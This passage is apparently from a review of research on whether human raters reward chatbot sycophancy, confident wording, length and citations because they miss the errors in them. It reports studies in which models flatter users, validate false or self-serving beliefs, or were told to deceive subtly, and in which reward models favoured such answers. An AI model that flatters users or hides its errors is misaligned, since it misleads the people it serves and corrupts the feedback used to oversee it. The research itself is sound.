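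The study's approval analysis covers 563,612 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Another Claude model classified the conversations. Overall, 79.8 percent of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment.

The researchers also looked for signs in the conversation that the potential harm had happened. Where users seemed to have adopted value judgments or taken actions that weren't true to them, the share of positive ratings was well below the baseline. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and come back to write things like "it wasn't me". But where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, the share was above the baseline. These included people who had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them, some of whom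 had ended relationships or confronted people as a result.

The study compares ratings of different conversations, mostly by different people, and doesn't follow anyone from an early thumbs up to a later thumbs down. So it doesn't show people changing their verdicts on bad advice after seeing what comes of it, as a larger version of the shopping experiment would. In its own summary, Anthropic says the pattern "reversed" in the cases where users had acted, but this refers to a difference between conversations, not to people changing their ratings.

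The low ratings also partly result from how the researchers identified these cases. Regret was one of the main signs that a user had acted against their own values, and people who express regret to a chatbot are presumably more likely to give it a thumbs down. A user who sent the same kind of message and was pleased with the result would be less likely to be included. Sharma and colleagues also attribute the low ratings to the expressions of regret. These cases are rare too: in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found signs of distorted actions in 0.018 percent and no signs that users had adopted distorted value judgments.

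Timing could explain some of the higher approval of potentially disempowering conversations. The share of positive ratings for all conversations rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent a year later. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common over the same period, so a disproportionate share of them came from months when ratings were higher overall. If they had all come from July 2025, their approval rate would have been about four percentage points above the overall baseline even if users rated them no higher than other conversations that month. Topic is a less likely explanation because the researchers found the same pattern across topics.

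Nobody measured some other differences. Someone who comes looking for reassurance may be easier to please than someone with a broken spreadsheet, whatever the chatbot does. Only some users leave ratings, and each rating applies to the whole conversation. To find out whether users preferred the disempowering parts, researchers would need to know how the same people would have rated a different reply at the same point. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have this information, but they reasonably point out that the ratings should have been lower if users had noticed those parts and disliked them.

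The approval may not have been a mistake, either. Anthropic's researchers suggest that it could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to someone else. In one of their invented test conversations, a user has a report due at 5 p.m., hasn't eaten by 1 p.m., and asks the chatbot to decide what to do next. A reward model gave a higher score to an answer that simply issued instructions than to one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. Many people in that position would want the instructions, even after thinking it over. Across 360 such prompts, choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. So whatever explains the thumbs-up ratings, the reward model they tested didn't strongly favor disempowering answers.

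The people who adopted false beliefs are perhaps the most useful comparison with the shopping experiment. They had acted on those beliefs, and some had suffered serious consequences, but most still held them. Their later ratings are no better informed than Joel's rating of the antibiotics after his cold has gone, because living through an outcome doesn't make a rating informed if the person never connects the outcome to the error.

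### Telling raters which answer is false

A more direct approach is to tell raters what is wrong with an answer, since they often don't notice it themselves. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 21 people evaluated AI answers to practical problems, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Each person saw one correct answer, one that broke a condition in the request, and one that contradicted the supporting material. Six people identified the broken condition and only one identified the contradiction. That difference could be chance in a group this small, but most people missed the problem in both cases.

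Very few experiments appear to have let people choose between two answers, shown them the factual errors, and then asked the same people to choose again. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) came close in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, but they told people which statements were false before asking them to choose. They knew of no earlier work that had tested preferences between true and false chatbot answers in this way.

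In one experiment, 71 paid online workers each saw five pairs of answers about recent events that ChatGPT couldn't have known about. One answer in each pair admitted that it might not know, and the other gave false information. The instructions explained this, but the participants still chose the false answer 69.6 percent of the time. The 355 choices aren't independent, because each person made five, but the result would be clearly above half even if everyone had made the same choice all five times.

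Some participants may have ignored the instructions. In a second version, 80 other people also had to judge whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true, and had to wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They chose the false answer almost as often, 68.3 percent of the time. Of the people who chose it, 85 percent judged the sentence correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, so most of them apparently knew what they had picked.

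This looks like evidence that many people share Marta's kind of preference, but there are other possible explanations. Participants may have chosen the false answer because it at least gave them something to read, and nothing in their lives depended on the information. When asked directly, people in the second version rated the importance of accurate information at 4.8 out of 5, but rated the idea that ChatGPT should provide information even if it is incorrect at only 1.25. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who say they prefer healthy food and then choose junk food.

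Their other two experiments are harder to interpret as showing that people prefer falsehoods. People chose between an ordinary ChatGPT answer and the same answer with true statements in bold and false ones crossed out. They chose the ordinary version 60.1 percent of the time. Participants commented that it looked neater, and that the marked version was more convenient for checking facts. In a separate group who had to check a sentence after choosing, only 51 percent chose the ordinary version. Both versions contained the same false statements, so people were mainly deciding whether the markings were useful enough to justify the clutter, and those who had to check a sentence valued the markings more.

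Everyone in these experiments was told the truth from the start, so there are no uninformed judgments to compare with the informed ones. Without the warning, people might have chosen the false answers over the admissions of ignorance 90 percent of the time, which would mean that knowing the truth changed many of their choices. If the rate would have been 70 percent, knowing the truth made almost no difference overall.

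## Do raters like flattery, or do they miss the errors that come with it?

The best-known evidence that human feedback rewards flattery is from 2023. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic that records which of two answers a crowdworker found more helpful. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, or closer to the user's own beliefs. Then they fitted a model that predicts the crowdworker's choice from those comparisons:

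$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ is how much raters seem to care about that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in reward split into 23 parts.

The model correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same dataset. No single feature mattered much, since when two answers differed in only one feature, the favored answer won at most about 56 percent of the time. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest features in every version of the analysis, although an assertive tone mattered more in some. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

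Other things being equal, raters slightly preferred responses that agreed with the user. They may have had a good reason, because the "agreement" feature covered agreement with users who were right as well as users who were wrong.

### Judging a stranger's false belief

In a second experiment, Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested only cases where the user was wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a test of common false beliefs and a podcast about health myths, and the rest from GPT-4. For each one, crowdworkers saw a message from a user stating the belief, an answer that agreed, and an answer that explained why the belief was false. Five people judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 judgments. The researchers told them not to look anything up.

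It was hard to spot what was wrong with the agreeing answers, because the researchers had told a language model to deceive people subtly and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts.

They also sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by how likely each was to be true according to another model, Claude 2. The easiest level includes the belief that 5G caused the coronavirus. The hardest includes the beliefs that the sun looks yellow from space and that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational. Raters generally preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 usually scored the correction higher too, but at the hardest level it scored the agreeing answer higher 45 percent of the time.

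These raters weren't the users who had stated the beliefs, so answers that agreed with those beliefs didn't flatter them. Some raters may have shared a belief, which nobody checked, but then they would be making Joel's mistake about the antibiotics. The effect of difficulty also suggests that raters were missing errors. If they had simply liked answers that agreed with the user, they should have liked them about as much when the belief was absurd as when it was plausible.

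The difficulty scale is rough, though. Claude 2 gave 76 percent of the misconceptions less than a 1 percent chance of being true, so the easier levels barely differ. The gold labels are also least certain at the harder levels. One "misconception" at the hardest level is that learning music helps boost your thinking, and a rater who agrees with it may have a reasonable disagreement with the researchers. The researchers acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true. They also never gave the raters the facts and asked again, so we don't know how many would have changed their verdicts.

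Raters who miss errors can produce a sycophantic model even if none of them enjoys flattery. The researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best answer to each. About 75 percent of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. A judge that chose a truthful answer whenever there was one would have cut this to about 25 percent.

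### Agreeing with people who are right

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a language model to label each user's claim in HH-RLHF and two other human preference datasets as valid, invalid, contested, or something else. The 2023 regression did not make this distinction. The model also rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. The researchers then counted how often people preferred the more agreeable answer.

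| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap (more minus less), all claims** | **+10.6** | **+8.6** | **+1.5** |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap on contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
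| Gap on invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the gap is 14.5 points when the user has made a valid factual claim and only 3.4 points when the user has made an invalid moral one. The 2023 regression used this dataset, so a good part of the agreement it detected was probably with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that feedback teaches flattery because raters generally like agreement.

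That is a fair claim about raters, but it is less reassuring about training. If most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

Small gaps can also grow in training. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Suppose a reward model learns exactly that preference, and the starting model agrees with the user 20 percent of the time. Under the ideal-case formula given earlier, the share of agreeing answers would rise to about 51 percent at $\beta = 4$. Real answers differ in many other ways, including accuracy, so this shows only that a weak preference can have a large effect.

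The most striking figure is the 23.4-point gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people ask their own questions and vote on two anonymous answers. Users there preferred agreement more strongly when they were wrong about a moral question than when they were right about a factual one. The three datasets differ in who judged the answers. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment's annotators, from five countries, took part in a project designed to study diverse values. The pattern fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that flattery gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

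The effect of stakes also fits this explanation. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones (16.3 points versus 7.8), but in HH-RLHF it was smaller (2.9 versus 12.5). Perhaps people want more support when something important in their own lives is at stake, while hired raters become more careful.

But the datasets also differ in their questions and answers. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also be better written or more informative, and the gaps aren't adjusted for that. The figures for particular kinds of claim can also rest on few comparisons. The researchers left out any group with 100 or fewer, but if the group behind the 23.4-point figure had only slightly more, and about half were ties, the margin of error would be around 13 points.

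Even a reliable 23.4-point gap wouldn't show that users knowingly chose flattery. Someone who makes an invalid moral claim presumably believes it, so an answer that agrees with it will look correct to them.

### Judging advice about yourself

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this situation with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The readers had voted against this person, but the participants didn't know that. They read a reply that either defended the person's behavior or sided with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was sycophantic for some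 of them.

In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both for an imagined dispute and for their own. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The replies also changed what people believed about the dispute. In the first imagined-dispute experiment, participants who read a sycophantic reply rated themselves about two points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. The reported percentages imply that the average rose from roughly 3.3 to 5.3, crossing the midpoint from "wrong" to "right". For real conflicts, the rise was about one point. Willingness to apologize or make amends fell by 28 percent in the first experiment and by 10 percent for real conflicts.

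This makes the quality ratings hard to interpret. When a sycophantic reply convinces people that they were right, it also looks accurate to them, so they think it is a good reply. Some of the 9 percent may therefore come from raters who are mistaken in the way Joel is, and some from raters who enjoyed the support.

Some results suggest that people took the replies as information. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. A compliment from a biased friend can still be pleasant, but it is less convincing. A warm, humanlike style made no detectable difference to how right people felt they were. These results concern people's beliefs about the dispute, though, and don't explain their ratings of the replies.

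Researchers could find out for the imagined disputes by telling participants how the Reddit readers had voted and asking them to rate the reply again. The real conflicts have no such gold label. Only one side of the story was available, and some of the 800 people were presumably in the right.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating a preference by letting people try the alternatives. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots that had the same instructions about tone. One chatbot affirmed their views, one stayed neutral, and one challenged them. When asked which chatbot they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 percent of participants chose the one that affirmed their views, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

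Their reasons sound more like Marta's than Joel's. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They weren't significantly more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In another of the experiments, 391 people each talked to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one got higher ratings for emotional support and for recognizing people's strengths, but about the same ratings for practical advice and new perspectives.

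A person can reasonably want to feel understood, and these people had at least seen the alternatives, but they didn't necessarily know what they were giving up. In a three-week experiment by the same researchers, the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than other chatbots' advice. Cheng and colleagues also report in their preprint that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. Someone who has heard only their own side may rate two pieces of advice as equally useful because they don't notice what one of them leaves out.

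Users who say "It understood me best" may also be mistaken. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support users' views, so it would have been just as supportive of someone who had behaved differently. Some people would find the conversation less comforting if they knew that, and others wouldn't mind.

No one in these experiments judged the same reply both as the person concerned and as an outsider. The evidence that people judge their own case differently from a stranger's therefore comes from comparing different people, who were usually reading different things.

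### When more flattery is less popular

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people slightly disliked extra flattery. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger, or how much tax a person would owe. They talked to an ordinary chatbot before some decisions, and before others to one with an added instruction to make them feel confident about the choice they were leaning toward.

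On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. These effects are tiny compared with switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2, which raised the usefulness rating by 0.18 points. But if people generally wanted as much flattery as they could get, they should have preferred the more sycophantic version.

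One likely reason the studies conflict is that they compared different amounts of flattery. The ordinary chatbot in this experiment was already sycophantic, with 62 percent of the considerations it raised supporting the user's initial leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77 percent. The experiment didn't include a version that was less sycophantic than usual. Cheng and colleagues did include one, and compared it with a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

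Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested both steps in one experiment. They had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less trustworthy. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

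| | Topic | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Less sycophantic than usual vs. about usual | People preferred the usual level |
| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | Personal situations | Neutral or challenging vs. sycophantic | 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot |
| Naveed and Fain | Public policy | Accuracy-first vs. usual | People preferred the usual level |
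| Naveed and Fain | Public policy | Usual vs. more sycophantic | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly impersonal decisions | Usual vs. more sycophantic | People slightly preferred the usual level |

Together, these results suggest that approval rises with agreement up to about the level of ordinary chatbots, then levels off or falls slightly. The evidence for the leveling off is fairly weak. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version, and their comparisons had margins of error of about a quarter of a point or more, so they could easily have missed a difference as small as 0.07.

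The accuracy-first chatbot may also have lost approval because of how it disagreed. The researchers didn't vary tone separately from agreement, and they warn that their results don't show people knowingly preferring wrong answers. In separate tests, a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 percent, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent. But the people discussing a four-day workweek never saw those failures, so we can't tell from their ratings how much they would have minded.

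Personal stakes could still be part of the explanation. People rated the accuracy-first chatbot lower even on policy questions, so disagreement can be unpopular without a personal conflict. A personal conflict may matter more for whether people want more flattery than usual. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions that involve people's identity or ego. A useful experiment that is still missing would have people talk to an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one about their own conflicts.

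People may also notice the drawbacks of flattery more easily in some tasks than in others. In the decision experiment, the ordinary chatbot made people's answers more accurate on questions that had a correct answer, and on average it moved people away from their initial leanings. The more sycophantic chatbot had almost no average effect on those leanings and made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary chatbot did, but they rated it less useful. They may have noticed that it gave them less information. In a personal dispute, the considerations missing from a flattering answer are often those of someone who isn't in the conversation, and a user who feels more certain has little reason to look for them.

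### A warning doesn't say what is wrong

If people approve of sycophantic answers because they don't realize that the chatbot is sycophantic, telling them should lower their approval. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI. The third group's banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group saw the same warning and a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

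Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust it a little less, see it as less objective, and feel less inclined to return to it. The largest effect was a drop of 0.18 standard deviations in trust in the chatbot's moral qualities. This means that about 55 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person who had seen the warning would have lower trust than one who hadn't. Only the longest warning reduced ratings of the answers' quality, by 0.14 standard deviations.

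The warnings didn't reliably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A small benefit is still possible. For both stronger warnings, the margin of error on feeling "in the right" includes a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations, which is larger than the 0.15 the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. People also felt just as understood and cared for with a warning as without one. This is some evidence that the comfort of a sycophantic conversation doesn't depend on thinking the chatbot is impartial, although people may not have believed the warning applied to their own conversation.

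The warning didn't tell anyone whether they were wrong, so these shouldn't be treated as informed verdicts. In an invented example, Priya thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she was right in an argument with her sister, and a chatbot agrees with her. If she thinks it agrees with 90 percent of people who are right and 40 percent of people who are wrong, she should now be 77 percent sure. If a warning convinces her that it agrees with everyone, its agreement isn't evidence either way, and she should go back to 60 percent but no lower.

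Now suppose a mediator hears both sisters and says that Priya was wrong. If Priya expects the mediator to say this to 80 percent of people who are wrong and 20 percent of people who are right, her confidence that she was right should drop to 27 percent. The mediator's verdict is evidence about the argument itself, whereas the warning was only evidence about the chatbot. In practice, she may struggle even to get back to 60 percent, because the chatbot also gave her reasons to think she was right, and she may still find them convincing after she stops trusting it.

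The same applies to factual questions. A banner saying that chatbots can be sycophantic wouldn't show Joel that antibiotics don't work on colds. He already believes they do, so he would have no reason to think the chatbot was wrong to agree with him this time. The pharmacist's note would show him that they don't. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues draw a similar contrast with fact-checking labels on specific false content, which earlier research found can reduce belief in it.

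Specific information can change what people believe without changing what they choose. In the experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, people usually chose the false answer even after being told it was false. In the warning-label experiment, by contrast, people's beliefs about their own conflicts hardly changed. If they kept approving of the chatbot, that could be because they liked flattery or because they still thought the chatbot was right.

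## Do confident and polished answers win because raters overlook what is wrong in them?

Flattery is only one reason raters might choose a wrong answer. They might also choose one because it sounds confident, runs to several paragraphs, has a neat layout or cites a lot of sources. Raters may like these features for themselves. A recipe, for example, is easier to follow as a numbered list. They may also treat the features as signs of quality, because people who write confidently or cite sources often know the subject. Or the features may hide errors by making raters less inclined to check or by giving them more to read.

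To tell these apart, researchers could use the four-answer design described earlier, with polish in place of warmth, and pair each polished answer with a plain version that has the same content, right or wrong. Suppose that polish is worth one point to raters who like it or trust it, and that noticing an error costs an answer one point. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts how often raters choose the polished version:

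| | Both correct | Both wrong | Either pair, once raters know what is right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like polish for itself | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Raters treat polish as a sign of accuracy | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Polish hides errors | 50% | 73% | 50% |

In the last row, raters notice the error in the plain version but miss it in the polished one.

Pairing a polished wrong answer with a plain correct one wouldn't be enough to answer this question. Even if many raters switched to the plain answer once they learned of the error, they might still like polish as much as before, and they might have missed the same error in a plain answer.

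No study seems to have run this whole test. Some experiments vary a feature at random without revealing any errors, and studies of public chatbot rankings only find correlations. Two studies come closer, because some of their participants could see the relevant facts.

### Confident wording

In an early experiment for *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about style. One instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, another for a cautious and uncertain one, and two more for complex or simple language. Crowdworkers, who were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors in each answer. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

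| Style instruction | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Excluding answers that refused the request, the number of cautious answers in which crowdworkers marked errors was 57 percent of the number the researchers marked. For assertive answers, it was only 9 percent. The two groups may not have marked the same answers, so crowdworkers could have caught an even smaller share of the real errors. They also missed more places where an assertive answer misrepresented the request.

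The researchers' percentages seem to rest on only about 50 or 60 answers per style, so we can't be sure that the assertive answers really contained more errors than the cautious ones. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers grew from 5.4 points for cautious answers to 22.3 for assertive ones, an increase only slightly larger than chance could easily explain. The researchers also acknowledge that their own annotations aren't strictly unbiased.

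Complex language didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers found about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex answers. If anything, complexity was a weak sign of accuracy in this experiment, although it seemed to hide repetition.

A separate group rated the answers' overall quality, and more assertive answers tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68). The experiment is good evidence that confident wording hides errors. But nobody told this group about the errors and asked them to rate again, so we don't know how much of the higher ratings came from raters overlooking errors.

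*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that hiding errors may not increase approval. Each of the 800 participants read an AI model's reasoning about a moral situation. The researchers had planted errors in many of the explanations and randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording. People noticed contradictions and invented details about two-thirds of the time, but a missing step only 39 percent of the time.

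Confident wording cut the odds that someone reported an error by about 39 percent compared with neutral wording. If 66 percent of people noticed an error in a neutral explanation, about 54 percent would notice it in a confident one. But this estimate also covers flawless explanations, and people reported errors in 15.5 percent of those, so some of the drop could come from fewer false alarms.

Confident wording hardly changed how much people agreed with the model's verdict or trusted it. They may have judged a moral verdict mostly by whether they already shared it, in which case the quality of the reasoning wouldn't matter much. The result might be different for a factual question, where the reader has no prior opinion.

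A confident tone is probably a poor sign of accuracy for raters to rely on. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true. They found that how assertive its explanations sounded was only weakly related to its internal certainty, which they estimated separately. The explanations tended to sound sure even when the model's internal certainty was low.

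Hedging helps most when it appears in the right places. In an experiment from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people read the history of a puzzle game and judged whether an AI worker had placed the latest piece correctly. People who saw only generic messages from the worker accepted 78.3 percent of wrong moves. A separate group who saw hedged messages accepted 36.4 percent, nearly as few as people who could see the board (30.1 percent).

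However, the hedges in that condition apparently depended on knowing which moves were wrong, so they acted more like corrections than a change of tone. When the hedges reflected the model's own uncertainty instead, people accepted 50.2 percent of wrong moves and weren't much better at telling right moves from wrong ones.

The group that could see the board gave nearly informed verdicts. Most people evidently didn't want to accept wrong moves, but accepted them when they couldn't see what had happened. However, each group had only about 42 people, and they were judging correctness, so we can't tell from the experiment whether anyone would still have preferred the more confident message.

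### Length and layout

Public chatbot rankings now often include an adjustment for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced one for Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score for each model in place of the reward, and the adjusted version adds differences in style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k d_k)}}$$

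Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores, $d_k$ is the standardized difference between the answers on style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is how much that feature seems to help. The features were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249. If two models are otherwise equal, an answer longer by one standard deviation wins about 56 percent of the time. The coefficient for lists was only 0.031, which corresponds to a win rate of less than 51 percent.

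The adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features. *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences, also adjusts for whether an answer has citations.

An adjusted ranking still uses the original votes, so it doesn't show how better-informed voters would rank the models. The adjustment estimates how much a feature helps on average and discounts it by the same amount for every model. Suppose two models write long, neatly formatted answers, but one is often wrong and voters don't notice. The adjustment lowers both models equally, so the gap between them stays the same. If voters like neat formatting because it is useful, the adjustment also removes something they want.

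Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined whether adjusting for style brings rankings closer to models' abilities. They analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government ranking that makes this adjustment by default. On its public leaderboard in July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

If style mostly misled voters, adjusting the ranking for formatting should make it match independent tests better. Across 38 models, scores on a broad index of capabilities had a correlation of 0.717 with the raw ranking and 0.703 with the adjusted one. The adjusted ranking also matched six narrower tests slightly less well, although every difference was small enough to be due to chance. The adjustment could still bring a modest improvement, but there is no sign of one in these data.

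Some detailed results suggest that people value length and formatting because they are useful. Length mattered much more among shorter answers, where being one standard deviation longer was associated with 45 percent higher odds of winning, compared with only 6 percent among longer answers. We would expect this if people want a complete answer but don't care much about extra text after that. Bold text was associated with winning for summaries and advice, where it can help readers find the main points, but not for translations.

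Other results are equally consistent with raters relying on quick impressions. Bold text was associated with 16 percent higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3 percent higher odds when they voted after continuing the conversation. People may rely less on appearance once they have read more, but they chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that separating bias from quality would take an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed.

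Few experiments have tested whether length hides errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals checked AI answers to reasoning problems. They correctly rejected an estimated 25 percent of short wrong answers, 54 percent of medium ones and 31 percent of long ones, which suggests that errors are harder to find in very short and very long answers. However, the experiment had only seven wrong answers, with a few at each length, so some errors may have been easier to spot for reasons other than length. The longest answer was also only 150 words, which is short for a chatbot.

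### Citations

Raters can check an answer by opening its citations, but a rater who never opens them sees only that they are there. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. Answers that cited more sources tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations were associated with winning (a coefficient of 0.29), and irrelevant ones almost as strongly (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

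If most voters had opened the links and cared what was in them, irrelevant citations should have helped much less. So voters were probably treating citations as a sign of quality. But the researchers stress that this is only a correlation, and answers with more citations of any kind may also be more thorough. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make a claim false, so voters who overlooked one may still have chosen the better answer.

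Researchers judging scientific answers seem harder to impress. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons from *SciArena* (2025), whose raters had access to the cited papers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. An answer with more diverse citations was 1.8 points more likely to win.

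These results conflict with Search Arena's less than they seem to. Hou and colleagues measured diversity as

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and so does one that cites the same four papers three times each. With diversity held constant, then, "more citations" largely means citing the same sources again. Researchers may dislike the clutter and still appreciate more sources. The two datasets also differ in their raters and questions, and access to a paper doesn't mean that a rater read it, so comparing them doesn't reveal what checking the sources does to a verdict.

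In one of two experiments that varied citations at random, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. People trusted the same text more when it had references, and broken or invented references raised trust just as much as valid ones. The experiment shows that references caused the increase, which the voting data couldn't establish. But people rated their trust in one result at a time, and the researchers didn't tell them which references were fake.

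In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded which participants checked the citations. The 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were web addresses taken at random from other people's questions.

People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations earned less trust than valid ones, unlike in Li and Aral's experiment. One possible reason is that a link taken from someone else's question immediately looks wrong, while an invented reference can look right until someone tries to open it.

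Participants could see a citation's address by hovering over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. We would expect this if people value citations as a sign of quality until they see that the citations are irrelevant.

But the participants chose when to check, and they probably checked the answers they already doubted. In general, they gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, so these ratings might have been just as low if they had never looked. Randomly choosing who learned that the citations were irrelevant would avoid this problem.

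## Do more time and more expertise change the verdict?

A rater can miss an error because they don't have time to find it or because they don't know enough to recognize it. Joel could study the two answers about his cold for an hour and still see nothing wrong with the one that recommends antibiotics. Someone checking a long calculation may know all the arithmetic but run out of time. Researchers can give raters more time or ask people who know the subject. But specialists are different people from the original raters, and may want different things from an answer.

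### Sandwiching

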